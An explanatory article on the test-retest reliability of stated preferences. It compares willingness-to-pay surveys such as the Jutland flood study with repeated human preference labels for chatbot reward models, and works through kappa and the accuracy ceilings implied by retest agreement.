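# Test-retest reliability of stated preferences and of human judgments of model outputs

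## What is being measured when people are asked the same preference question twice?

Test-retest reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated on the same object. This is easy to check with a bathroom scale by weighing the same person twice in a row. It is harder to check with preferences, because the instrument is a question and the object is a person, who may remember the first answer, may have changed their mind since, or may never have had a settled view.

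Economists and AI developers both rely on stated preferences, the preferences people give in answer to a survey question, as opposed to those inferred from a purchase or some other act. Economists ask members of the public how much money a policy is worth to them, and officials compare the answers with the policy's cost. AI developers ask people which of two chatbot responses is better and train models on their choices.

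In 2005, researchers posted a questionnaire to 1,413 people on the west coast of Jutland, Denmark, all living less than five metres above sea level. It asked how much they would pay each year for a project that would make floods less frequent than the existing one in a hundred years. Five years later, with no flood in between, the same people received the same questionnaire. *Disentangling the Pure Time Effect From Site and Preference Heterogeneity Effects* (Fetene, Olsen and Bonnichsen, 2013) compared the answers of the 150 residents who gave usable replies both times. Fifty-eight (39%) named the same sum, 56 named a higher sum the second time, and 36 named a lower one.

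The chatbot study is more recent, and the gap between tests was much shorter. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of responses to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One response in each pair drew on stored facts about the user and the other did not. Participants rated each pair on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. In 51 of 75 comparisons (68%), they favoured the same response as before. In the other 24, they switched sides or moved to "about the same".

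Those percentages are retest agreement, the share of repeated questions to which the same person gives the same answer. They are not directly comparable because the chance of repeating an answer at random differs. An annotator choosing randomly between two options would repeat the same choice half the time, while a Jutland resident, who could write down any sum, would rarely repeat one by chance.

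### Asking for a price, asking for a choice

The Danish survey used contingent valuation, which asks people directly how much money a described good is worth to them. Their answer is their willingness to pay (WTP), the most they say they would pay for it. The question in Jutland was open-ended, so respondents wrote in a figure. Other surveys ask respondents whether they would pay a given price, or have them pick from a card of amounts.

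In a choice experiment, respondents make a series of choices between options described by attributes, rather than naming a price for the thing being valued. An invented task might offer a large wood ten kilometres away for €30 a year, or a small one two kilometres away for €10. From many such choices, the analyst estimates how much weight people give to size, distance and cost. Dividing the weight on distance by the weight on cost gives their willingness to pay per kilometre. If an extra kilometre puts people off as much as an extra €2 a year, they are willing to pay €2 a year to have the wood a kilometre closer. In *Temporal stability of preferences and willingness to pay for natural areas*, Schaafsma, Brouwer and colleagues (2014) gave the same people the same online choice tasks twice, a year apart.

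Comparing two chatbot responses is a bit like a choice task without a list of attributes. The annotator (a person who judges model outputs) has to notice how the responses differ, decide which differences matter, and then choose.

### From preference labels to a reward model

A preference label is an annotator's record of which response is better. Nathan Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of his course on these methods that some interfaces allow a tie, while the eight-point scale used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude required annotators to favor one response. This difference mostly disappears before training, because almost everyone reduces the judgments to one "chosen" and one "rejected" response.

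The reward model learns from these pairs. It is a model, usually a neural network, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score r. To connect scores with choices, developers use a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Suppose response A has a score of 2 and response B a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the probability that an annotator prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(-1)), or roughly 73%. The probability depends only on the gap, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, and equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the network to make the labels people gave as probable as possible under the formula. The developer then uses the reward model to pick the best of several outputs, or to fine-tune a chatbot to produce high-scoring responses. The second procedure is called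 reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

For one person and one pair, that 73% is a choice probability, p, the chance that the person picks option A on a new occasion. An annotator with a p of 0.73 will sometimes pick B, which is consistent with the formula and need not be an error.

Economists fit related models to choice surveys. In a random-utility model, each option has a utility for the chooser plus a random disturbance, and the chooser picks the option with the larger total. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes standard RLHF this way, with a hidden utility for every annotator and every response. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley-Terry formula. A derivation from EPFL, the technical university in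 Lausanne, uses the same step to reach the logit model, a standard tool for choice surveys.

The meaning of the random term is less settled than the algebra. The economist Daniel McFadden, looking back in Access Magazine, credits the psychological work of Thurstone, Marschak and Luce for the ideas behind his own models of travel choice. In his models, the probabilities came from differences in taste across a population, which lead some people to take the train and others to drive. McFadden's team forecast that the new Bay Area rail system would carry 6.3% of work trips, and it carried 6.2%, while the official forecast had been about 15%. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) instead uses the random term to let one decision maker respond differently when the same pair is presented again.

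The same equation can describe a group of people who have firm preferences but disagree with each other, or a single person who wavers. If each person answers each question only once, the two cases produce the same data.

### Reliability, validity and the average answer

Intra-annotator agreement is how well one annotator's judgments match their own earlier ones, while inter-annotator agreement is how well different people's judgments match. If two annotators pick opposite responses on half of all pairs, they might have firm but different tastes, or they might both be guessing. Only asking each of them again would distinguish the two cases.

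Individual answers can also change when the average barely does. The median sum in Jutland was 500 Danish kroner (about €65) in both years, and the mean fell from 900 to 779, a drop too small to be statistically significant in a sample of that size. Yet 92 of the 150 residents changed their answer. Among those who raised it, the median rose from 200 kroner to 700; among those who lowered it, the median fell from 1,200 to 350. A steady average may be enough for an official who wants to know whether flood defences are worth their cost, but it is not much use to a developer who wants a chatbot to suit one particular user.

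People can answer a question the same way every time and still be answering a different question from the one intended. Reliability is whether a measurement repeats, and validity is whether it measures what it is supposed to. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether RLHF labels reflect real preferences, gives the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". That person's labels may be very reliable, but they don't measure what the developer intended if the developer had emotional support in mind.

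In the flood survey, some respondents read about a project that would cut the risk to one flood in 200 years, and others about one that would cut it to one in 500. The second project offers more protection, yet the amounts people said they would pay barely differed, and in 2010 the average was slightly lower for the larger reduction. Fetene and colleagues mention that people may see almost no value in making floods rarer once they are that rare, which would not undermine the survey's validity. Alternatively, respondents may have been valuing flood protection in general and giving little thought to the amount on offer. Under either explanation, a resident could give the same answer every time.

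### Three readings of a changed answer

People sometimes change their answer because their views have changed. Among the 150 repeat respondents in Jutland, the share who thought the area needed better protection rose from 11% to 56% between the surveys, a period that included the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen. Such a change is much less likely when the retest comes after three days, but carry-over is more likely. Carry-over is the influence of a remembered first answer on the second, and it makes people look more consistent than they are.

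Even when a person's preference has not changed, inconsistent answers can be explained in several ways, and counting the answers cannot show which explanation is right. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that binary choices reveal a gap in reward only relative to the amount of noise. A gap of 1 with a noise level of 1 gives a 73% probability of choosing the higher-reward option, and so does a gap of 3 with a noise level of 3. Someone with a strong preference who answers carelessly can therefore produce the same record as someone with a weak preference who answers carefully.

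Under the noise interpretation, an annotator has a stable preference, and their answers depart from it through random error, for example because they misread a sentence, clicked the wrong button, or were tired. The second answer is another measurement of the same preference. If the two answers conflict, at least one is a mistake, and enough repetitions would show which. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the Bradley-Terry model this way: each item has an underlying strength, and the preferences we observe are "a noisy reflection" of it.

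On the indifference reading, a person who changes their answer values the options about equally, or cannot rank them, and picks one only because the form requires it. Neither answer is a mistake, since neither option was better for that person. Similarly, Fetene and colleagues suggest that people may know only an approximate range for their maximum WTP, so someone who happens to name a figure near the top of the range one year will probably name a lower one later. On this reading, the second answer shows how wide the range is, or how close the options are in value.

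The construction reading poses the biggest problem for measuring existing preferences, because it holds that people form a preference while answering, from whatever the question makes salient. Ghafouri and colleagues, who take the idea from the psychologist Paul Slovic, describe an annotator who rated a chatbot's neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 out of 100 on one occasion and 54 on another. They think the rating depended on whether the answer struck the annotator as balanced or evasive at the time. Both ratings may be sincere. On this reading, the second rating shows what the person made of the question that day, and there is no earlier preference to correct it against. Economists have the same worry about their surveys. According to *Stability of willingness-to-pay for coastal management*, stated-preference methods assume well-formed preferences that are robust over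 time, which the construction view calls into question.

The extreme case of this reading is the non-attitude, an answer given by someone who holds no view on the question. The person has no preference to retrieve, and the content may offer hardly anything from which to build one. The political scientist Philip Converse raised the problem in 1964, after finding that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly from one interview to the next. Researchers still dispute whether this showed missing opinions or poor measurement. Ghafouri and colleagues give a chatbot example in which one annotator saw the greeting "Hello" and a stock reply offering help on three occasions, and scored the exchange 10, 50 and 100.

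### What to do with a flipped label

An annotator may prefer response A on Monday and response B on Thursday. If the change is noise, the developer should collect more judgments and use the majority, and should accept that even a perfect reward model would sometimes disagree with individual labels. If the annotator is indifferent, the developer should record a tie, because picking either response would invent a preference. The usual "chosen" and "rejected" labels don't allow for ties. If the annotator constructed the preference on the spot, the developer should examine how the question was asked. The responses may have appeared in a different order on Thursday, or an earlier item may have made the annotator think about accuracy. Collecting more answers to the same question would then give a more precise estimate of the preference it elicits, including any bias it introduces.

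Developers choose how to interpret unstable preferences when they decide which judgments to use. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had first called a response "much better" preferred it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% for those who had called it "slightly better". The researchers therefore built and tested their reward model on only the strong preferences, which were 291 of the 821 judgments that had passed their quality checks. This was sensible if the slight preferences were mostly errors. But if they came from people who found the two responses about equally good, the model was built and tested without the cases in which the responses should get nearly equal scores.

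## What does a retest agreement figure tell us?

Psychologists have studied people's changing answers for more than a century, because they needed to know how far to trust a test score. Their standard model, classical test theory, treats every answer as the sum of two parts:

answer = true score + error

*Bias and precision in true‐score estimation* (van der Ark, Emons and colleagues, 2026) defines a person's true score as the average of the scores they would get by taking the same test again and again under identical circumstances. Error is the difference between that average and the score on a given occasion. Despite its name, a true score need not be a preference the person really holds. Suppose a woman would offer €20 for flood protection on half of all occasions and €80 on the other half, depending on what came to mind. Her true score is €50, an amount she never offers. Even someone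 who makes up a new preference each time has a true score, so the model is compatible with all three readings of a changed answer and does not make the noise reading correct by definition.

### What a retest correlation measures

People's answers differ partly because their true scores differ and partly because of error. Reliability is the share of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) that comes from true scores. If the standard deviation in a town is €30 for true scores and €20 for errors, the variances are 900 and 400, and the reliability is 900/1,300, or 0.69.

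Nobody can observe true scores, but a retest can estimate reliability without them. If true scores stay the same between two rounds and the errors are unrelated, the two sets of answers share only the true scores, so the correlation between the rounds equals the reliability. *The Reliability of Willingness-to-Pay Responses in the Contingent Valuation Method* (Jorgensen, 2023) reports that most of the methodologically sound retests of willingness to pay have found correlations of 0.50 to 0.70. Under the classical model, 30% to 50% of the variance in those surveys' answers would be error.

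A correlation compares people with each other, and it can be high even if nobody repeats an answer. Suppose four residents offer €10, €30, €50 and €70, and a year later each offers €10 more. Retest agreement is zero, but the correlation is 1. If they instead offer €50, €10, €70 and €30 in the second year, the average is still €40, but the correlation is zero and a resident's first answer doesn't help predict the second.

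Averages are more stable in larger groups because individual errors mostly cancel out. If each person's answer is typically €40 away from their true score, the average over 1,000 people is typically off by a little over €1. The same is true of preference labels. Suppose 1,000 annotators choose between two responses by tossing a coin, once on Monday and again on Thursday. Each day, about 50% will choose the first response, give or take three points, even though about half of the annotators will have switched. The economists Bishop and Boyle judge a valuation method by how closely the averages from different surveys agree. Jorgensen objects that this leaves out the random error in each respondent's answer.

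A low correlation doesn't always mean people answer carelessly. If everyone in a town values a project at about €50, the true scores have almost no variance and the retest correlation will be close to zero, even if nobody's answer changes by more than a few euros. *Psychometrics in experimental psychology* makes a similar point with a simulated learning experiment. Every participant's score rose both times, but true scores did not differ between participants, so the retest reliability meant little.

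Error also weakens correlations with other things, an effect known as attenuation. An economist who wants to know whether richer people would pay more has to work with answers that contain error, and the error has nothing to do with income. The formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

*Towards the Validation of Executive Functioning Assessments* gives an example in which two measures have reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.70. Their observed correlation is 0.50, but the correlation between their true scores is 0.67. A survey can therefore fail a validity test because its answers are noisy, even if it measures the right thing.

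The model is also useful when each person has given only one answer. Van der Ark and colleagues describe Kelley's method, which moves each answer toward the group average, and moves it further when reliability is lower. With a reliability of 0.6 and an average of €40, an offer of €100 becomes an estimate of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = €76. These estimates are more accurate on average than the raw answers, but less accurate for people whose true scores are extreme. The same movement toward the average may partly explain the changed answers in Jutland, where residents who lowered their figure had mostly started high and those who raised it had mostly started low.

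### Agreement beyond chance

Preference labels are choices rather than amounts, so researchers usually report the percentage of matching labels, or kappa, which corrects that percentage for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two sets of answers would match if each kept its own mix of "yes" and "no" but they were otherwise unrelated. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, illustrate this with two specialists who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit to breed. One specialist passed 58 and the other 53. Chance agreement is (58/60 × 53/60) + (2/60 × 7/60), or 86%. The specialists agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, which is barely above chance, and kappa is 0.18. Kowalska and colleagues then altered the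 data so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common, still with seven disagreements.

| | Both "yes" | Both "no" | Different answers | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 52 | 1 | 7 | 88% | 86% | 0.18 |
| Balanced data | 27 | 26 | 7 | 88% | 50% | 0.77 |

In the real data, almost all of the agreement is both people saying "yes", which each did most of the time anyway. Of the eight dogs that failed at least one examination, only one failed both.

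AI researchers run into the same problem. Two annotators checked 200 pairs for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how AI systems use what they know of a user's preferences. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was zero. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* describes a case where all the agreement is on one answer and kappa is negative.

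These results are unsurprising if nearly every item gets the same answer, because there is then little variation for a second judgment to confirm, as in the town where everyone values the project at €50. It makes sense to report both figures and to ignore the verbal labels that often accompany them. Kowalska and colleagues call the cut-offs for these labels somewhat arbitrary, and a kappa of 0.18 is "slight" agreement on one scale and "poor" on two others.

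The formula also works for one annotator's first and second answers. Skew is usually a smaller problem with these pairs of answers if the developer shuffles which response appears on the left. The annotator should then choose left and right about equally often, which makes chance agreement 50% and kappa 2 × agreement − 1. A retest agreement of 68% gives a kappa of 0.36.

### From agreement to an accuracy ceiling

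Developers also want to know the accuracy ceiling, which is the highest accuracy that any predictor, such as a reward model, could reach on inconsistent labels. Retest agreement puts limits on this ceiling.

Take one annotator and one pair of responses, with p again the chance of picking the first. Assume that p stays the same and that the first answer has no influence on the second. The annotator picks the first response twice with probability p² and the second response twice with probability (1−p)². If p is 0.8, that makes 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Writing E for the average over all annotators and pairs, the expected agreement is:

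A = E[p² + (1−p)²]

The next steps are easier with q = |2p−1|, which measures how strongly the annotator leans one way. It is 0 for a coin toss, 1 for a certain choice, and 0.6 when p is 0.8 or 0.2. The likelier choice has probability (1+q)/2 and the other has (1−q)/2. Squaring and adding them gives (1+q²)/2, so:

A = (1 + E[q²])/2

A perfect predictor would know every p and always bet on the likelier choice. It would be right with probability (1+q)/2, so the ceiling is:

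C = (1 + E[q])/2

Since q lies between 0 and 1, q² is never larger than q, and the ceiling cannot be lower than the agreement. There is an upper limit as well. The average of a set of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so E[q] is at most √E[q²], which equals √(2A−1). Together:

A ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2A−1))/2

For the 68% retest agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 2A−1 is 0.36 and its square root is 0.6, so the ceiling on accuracy lies between 68% and 80%. These limits are approximate because the formula ignores "about the same" answers. A reward model that predicts 67% of such labels correctly might be one to thirteen points below the ceiling.

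The 0.36 is also the kappa from above. It is also the reliability in classical test theory if left and right win equally often and a researcher codes the choices as +1 and −1.

Cover and Hart (1967) proved the same inequality for a different purpose in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*. They studied a rule that gives a new case the label of the most similar labeled case. With enough labeled cases, the nearest one is practically identical to the new one, so the rule fails about as often as two independent labels of the same case disagree. If R is the lowest error rate any method could achieve, the rule's error rate approaches a limit of at most 2R(1−R). The proof required some conditions on the data, which Devroye (1981) removed in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*. A disagreement rate of 32% means that R is at least 20%, which gives the same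 80% ceiling.

If we knew p for every pair, we could calculate the ceiling directly instead of using the inequality. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) takes this approach, averaging the probability of the less likely label without training a classifier. But two answers per pair are far too few to estimate p. If we used the share of each answer as p, we would set p to 0 or 1 for the 68% of pairs with matching answers and to 0.5 for the rest. The resulting ceiling would be 84%, which is higher than the inequality allows. Poor estimates can also make the ceiling too low. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) gives an example from image recognition in which the estimated minimum error was larger than an existing model's error.

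### Three ways to get 68%

The gap between 68% and 80% exists because very different groups of annotators can produce the same agreement.

In one group, annotators pick the response they favor with probability p = 0.8 on every pair. In another, annotators are certain about 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 64%. They repeat all of their certain answers and half of the rest, for a retest agreement of 36% + 32% = 68%.

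Suppose instead that annotators are still certain about 36% of pairs, but the framing of the question determines their choice on the other 64%. They might choose one response if the previous item made them think about accuracy, and the other if it made them think about tone. If each framing comes up at random half the time, the framing will be the same on both occasions half the time, and agreement is again 68%.

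| Annotators | Retest agreement | Ceiling if the framing is unknown | Ceiling if the framing is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| p is 0.8 for every pair | 68% | 80% | 80% |
| 36% certain, 64% coin tosses | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| 36% certain, 64% settled by framing | 68% | 68% | 100% |

The rows correspond to the noise, indifference and construction readings, in that order, and a researcher who has only the 68% agreement figure cannot tell which one applies. Even in the first row, a p of 0.8 might mean either that annotators make a mistake on one question in five or that the framing produces the same response four times out of five.

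Asking more often is of limited help. A third round would not separate the annotators with a p of 0.8 from the coin-tossers, because both groups would give the same answer all three times on 52% of pairs. Ten rounds would separate them clearly, since the annotators with a p of 0.8 would give the same answer every time on 11% of pairs and the coin-tossers on 36%, but few people could judge the same pair ten times without remembering it. No number of rounds would separate coin tosses from random framing unless the researcher recorded or controlled the framing.

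### Carry-over and real change

The derivation assumed no carry-over, meaning that annotators do not repeat earlier choices from memory. Carry-over raises agreement. If annotators repeat a fifth of their choices from memory and agree with themselves on 60% of the rest, measured agreement is 20% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%, but the ceiling for fresh judgments is between 60% and 72%.

The calculation also assumed that p stays the same between the test and the retest. Suppose annotators would normally match their earlier answers 75% of the time, but have since reversed their preference on 14% of the pairs, so that a p of 0.9 becomes 0.1. They match on only 25% of the reversed pairs, so overall agreement is 0.86 × 75% + 0.14 × 25% = 68%. The labels from either day are then more predictable than the retest suggests, with a ceiling on prediction accuracy between 75% and 85%.

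Keeping the framing constant raises agreement much as memory does. If the developer shows every item in the same order and layout both times, annotators whose answers depend on framing will repeat every answer, and agreement will be 100% even though their preferences are no more settled than before.

Groh (2025), in *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability*, works out the equivalent for correlations:

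retest correlation = stability × reliability + error correlation × (1 − reliability)

Stability is the correlation between people's true scores on the two occasions. Their errors are positively correlated when something such as memory or a shared framing affects both answers. A reliability of 0.8 with a stability of 0.75 and uncorrelated errors gives a retest correlation of 0.60, but a reliability of 0.6 with a stability of 0.8 and an error correlation of 0.3 gives the same result. A single correlation cannot determine all three unknowns, and Groh concludes that separating them takes at least three occasions. Changing the interval between two tests doesn't solve the problem, because a longer interval reduces carry-over but allows more real change, and a shorter one does the opposite.

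*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposes checking consistency without a second round by looking for circular preferences, where an annotator prefers the first text to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. This avoids carry-over from repeated questions and saves the cost of a retest. But if annotators have to pick a winner every time, six of the eight possible patterns for three texts contain no circle, so someone answering at random would pass 75% of the time. Amidei therefore considers the check unsuitable for forced choices. It is also less appropriate for broad criteria such as overall quality, because an annotator may judge one pair on grammar and the next on fluency.

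## Does willingness to pay stay the same over months and years?

Officials often reuse old survey answers. Fetene and colleagues mention that the US Natural Resources Conservation Service relied on values from earlier studies more than 1,000 times in 15 years when it assessed small recreation projects. This saves the cost of a new survey, but it works only if people would still give roughly the same answers.

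Some economists have tested this by surveying the same people again, which shows who changed their answer and by how much. But many people don't reply the second time, and those who do may differ from the rest. In Jutland, 581 people gave usable answers in 2005, and only 150 of them did so again in 2010. In 2005, those 150 had been willing to pay an average of 900 kroner, compared with 770 for the whole sample.

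Other economists ask a new sample of people the same questions. These people have no earlier answers to remember, but the comparison only shows whether the average changed, and the average can stay the same while individuals change their answers. If the average does change, the reason might be that the second sample contains different kinds of people.

### Going back to the same people

The first retests were a response to doubts about contingent valuation as a whole. Kealy, Montgomery and Dovidio (1990) explain in *Reliability and predictive validity of contingent values* that the method collects verbal reports of what people would pay, and that analysts were unsure how far to trust them. A retest can show whether people give the same answer again, but not whether they would actually pay. In an earlier study, Kealy and others (1988) waited only two weeks before the retest, and Fetene and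 colleagues count it among the studies that found stable values.

Loomis (1989), in *Test-Retest Reliability of the Contingent Valuation Method*, asked visitors and members of the general public an open-ended question about how much they would pay to preserve a lake, then asked them again nine months later. The correlation between first and second answers was 0.78 for visitors and 0.42 for the general public. The average offer, however, did not change significantly.

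The correlation may be higher for visitors because they know what the lake is worth to them and other people don't. Visitors may also differ more from one another, with some going every weekend and others once a decade, and that alone would raise the correlation.

Many later surveys replaced the open-ended question with a yes/no question about a given price, which varied from person to person. A retest in this format can miss changes in willingness to pay. Someone whose willingness to pay drifts between €40 and €60 will always say yes to €20, and will look inconsistent only if the price falls within that range. Loomis tried this format in 1990, again with a gap of nine months. *Testing the Limits of Temporal Stability* (Neher, Duffield and colleagues, 2017) reports that average willingness to pay did not differ significantly between the test and the retest.

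People's answers also stay fairly stable when an interviewer challenges them. Loomis and González-Cabán (1997), in *How certain are visitors of their economic values of river recreation*, challenged visitors who had agreed to pay a given price per trip to keep water flowing in a river, then asked again with the price converted to a yearly amount. About 5% switched to no, and estimated willingness to pay fell from $12.81 to $11.96 per trip, which was not a significant change. But the visitors had given their first answer moments earlier and may not have wanted to contradict themselves. The researchers also challenged only those who had said yes, so they could not detect switches from no to yes.

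Some of the other retests are very small. Fetene and colleagues point out that only 14 people gave valid answers in every round of Cameron's (1997) study of an Australian river, and that some participants attended monthly meetings about the river between rounds. Jorgensen lists several health studies with correlations between 0.51 and 0.94, each based on 47 to 97 people. With 50 respondents, a measured correlation of 0.70 is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.52 to 0.82.

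The Jutland survey is larger and has a much longer gap between rounds. Fetene and colleagues examined why some residents had changed their offers and concluded that the changes were not just random. Residents who no longer wanted better flood protection had lowered their offers by about 278 kroner relative to the others. Residents whose incomes had risen had raised theirs by about 249 kroner, although that result was only significant at the 10% level.

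The 2005 offer itself, though, was by far the strongest predictor. For every extra krone a resident had offered in 2005, the change in their offer over the next five years was 0.72 kroner lower. By this estimate, two otherwise similar residents who were 100 kroner apart in 2005 would be only 28 kroner apart in 2010. Random error alone would produce such a movement toward the average. If true scores had stayed the same, the reliability of the 2005 answers would be roughly 0.28 under the classical model. This figure is rough because offers ran from zero to 10,000 kroner, and a few very large ones could have influenced it heavily.

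Another of their results is ambiguous. Residents whose views on flood protection had changed were more likely to have raised their offers, and also more likely to have lowered them, than to have left them unchanged. They may have reconsidered the flood risk, with some becoming more worried and others less. But people who answer every question a little carelessly would also tend to change both their opinions and their offers.

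### Memory and correlated answers

Retesting the same people raises two statistical problems that surveying a fresh sample doesn't: correlated answers and carry-over. McConnell, Strand and Valdés examined both in *Testing Temporal Reliability and Carry-over Effect* (1998). They asked anglers whether they would accept a given sum to give up sport fishing, and asked again two months later. Fetene and colleagues report that the average and median values were stable between the two surveys, as were the factors that predicted people's answers.

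The problem with correlated answers is that the usual test for a difference between two averages assumes that they come from unrelated people. Someone who offers a lot in the first round will probably offer a lot in the second as well. If the spread of answers is similar in both rounds, the correct standard error is:

standard error of the change = standard error for unrelated samples × √(1 − correlation between rounds)

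With a correlation of 0.6, the correct standard error is 63% of the one for unrelated samples, so an economist who ignores the correlation will sometimes miss a real change and report that values are stable.

Loomis used a paired test, which accounts for the correlation between each person's two answers. Fetene and colleagues compared the two Jutland rounds as if the answers had come from 300 different people, and obtained a t-statistic of 0.96, where about 2 is needed for significance. A correlation of 0.5 would raise it to about 1.4, so their finding of no significant difference probably holds.

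Carry-over is harder to deal with. One way to look for it is to survey new people at the time of the retest. If the first survey affected people, for example by making them think about the subject for weeks afterwards, their second answers should differ from those of newcomers. Fetene and colleagues surveyed 247 new residents in 2010. The newcomers offered an average of 795 kroner and the repeat respondents 779, and having taken part before made no significant difference. McConnell and his co-authors split their sample in a similar way.

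This comparison can miss the most obvious kind of carry-over, which is people repeating answers they remember. If all repeat respondents do this and preferences in the town have not changed, their average will match the newcomers' average. The test will then find no carry-over, even though memory alone has produced a correlation of 1 between rounds. Few residents of Jutland are likely to have remembered the exact sum they wrote on a form five years earlier. Memory is a more serious concern after two months, and more serious still in a Nigerian study of mosquito nets that re-interviewed people within a month.

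### Fresh samples across two years, five years and thirty

In 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil into Prince William Sound in Alaska, and economists used contingent valuation to put a price on the damage. Three years later, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) convened a panel to assess how reliable such estimates were. The panel worried, among other things, that the answers might depend on when the interviews took place. It recommended averaging over separate samples drawn at different times, and warned that a clear trend over time would cast doubt on the result.

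Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1997), in *Temporal Reliability of Estimates From Contingent Valuation*, tested whether the amount people would pay to protect Prince William Sound from future oil spills changed with the date of the interview. They found no significant difference. Neher and colleagues add that the interviews spanned two years and that the share of people who said yes at each price was stable.

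Studies with longer gaps give less consistent results. Brouwer and Bateman (2005) analyzed yes/no surveys from 1991 and 1996 about flood control in a recreational wetland. According to Fetene and colleagues, willingness to pay fell by a statistically significant amount after adjusting for inflation. Whitehead and Hoban (1999) also found that willingness to pay for cleaner air and water fell over five years. In Jutland, the average for the full 2005 sample was only 3% below the average for the newcomers in 2010. Neher and colleagues report that Price, Dupont and Adamowicz (2017), who studied stability across question formats, found no significant difference in average willingness to pay between 2004 and 2012.

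Neher and colleagues' own study has the longest gap. In 1985, researchers surveyed people who had taken private boat trips down the Colorado River through the Grand Canyon. They asked whether the boaters would still have gone if the trip had cost a given amount more, and repeated the question for four levels of water flow. Neher and colleagues put the same questions to people who made the trip in 2014 and 2015. They could not easily go back to the same boaters, because the trip often lasts 18 days and most people make it only once.

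To turn yes/no answers into an average, they fitted the same kind of S-shaped curve that reward models use:

P(yes) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b × price)))

Here a determines how many people would go at no extra cost, and b how quickly they drop out as the price rises. Counting nobody's willingness to pay as less than zero, the average is ln(1 + exp(a))/b. The results, with the 1985 figures adjusted for inflation, were:

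| Water flow (cubic feet per second) | 1985 survey | 2015 survey | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $518 | $628 | +21% |
| 13,000 | $1,144 | $1,227 | +7% |
| 22,000 | $1,168 | $1,382 | +18% |
| 40,000 | $973 | $1,094 | +12% |

None of the four differences is statistically significant. This is impressive after thirty years, but the test was not very sensitive. At 22,000 cubic feet per second, only a difference of at least about $260, or 22%, would have been significant. All four averages were also higher in 2015, but they are not independent evidence because the same people answered all four questions.

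The fitted curves also changed in ways the averages don't show. At 40,000 cubic feet per second, the fitted 1985 curve has 87% of boaters willing to go at no extra cost and 9% willing to pay an extra $2,000. In the 2015 curve, those figures are 72% and 20%. Fewer people wanted the trip at that flow, but those who did were less put off by the price, and the two changes largely cancelled out in the average. Neher and colleagues therefore concluded that average willingness to pay was stable but that the relationship between price and people's answers may not have been.

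Stable answers should also be easier to get from Grand Canyon boaters than from people asked about air pollution or flood risk, who have much less experience to draw on. Boaters know what they are valuing because they have just spent more than two weeks on the trip, and the canyon has not changed much. Boaters in both surveys ranked the same five features of the trip as most important, in the same order, starting with the unique natural setting.

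### When willingness to pay ought to change

Neher and colleagues point out that stable answers are a good sign only if the thing being valued has stayed the same. If a river becomes polluted and people still say they would pay as much to boat on it, something is wrong with the survey. Whitehead and Aiken (2003) argue in *Temporal Reliability of Willingness to Pay from the National Survey* that economists should call a survey unreliable only if they cannot adequately explain why the answers changed.

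A change in the answers can come from a change in the questionnaire. Whitehead and Aiken compared large national samples of American anglers, deer hunters and wildlife watchers from 1991 and 1996, and willingness to pay was significantly lower in 1996 for every activity. But the question had changed slightly. In 1991, anglers said whether they would have taken any fishing trips at all if their costs had been higher. In 1996, they said whether they would have taken any in their home state, so an angler who would have gone to another state instead could answer no. Whitehead and Aiken suspect that the new wording accounts for the drop.

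A change in income is a more legitimate reason for willingness to pay to change, since richer people can afford to pay more. Average disposable income per household in the survey area in Jutland rose by 13% between 2005 and 2010. Fetene and colleagues tried the standard correction, which scales up the old average in line with income. This gave a 2010 forecast of 1,017 kroner for the 150 repeat respondents, but their actual average was 779. The uncorrected 2005 average of 900 was closer. In the Grand Canyon surveys, income had a significant effect in only one of eight models, so Neher and colleagues corrected only for prices.

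Shocks are a better test of whether willingness to pay changes when it should. Economists have surveyed new samples of people to measure the effects of sharp economic shifts, as Metcalfe and Baker did in 2015, and of political upheaval. A well-functioning survey should find that willingness to pay falls after people lose their jobs.

A change in attitudes can also be a good reason for willingness to pay to change, but the evidence is mixed. In Whitehead and Hoban's study, the five-year fall in willingness to pay was no longer significant once they accounted for people's changed attitudes. Brouwer and Bateman found the opposite when they used a formula fitted to the 1991 answers to predict the 1996 answers. The formula worked when it included only factors suggested by economic theory, such as income, and failed when they added attitudes. In Jutland, many more of the repeat respondents wanted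 better flood protection in 2010 than in 2005, so their average offer should have risen if attitudes were driving it, but it fell.

### Does a retest confuse error with change?

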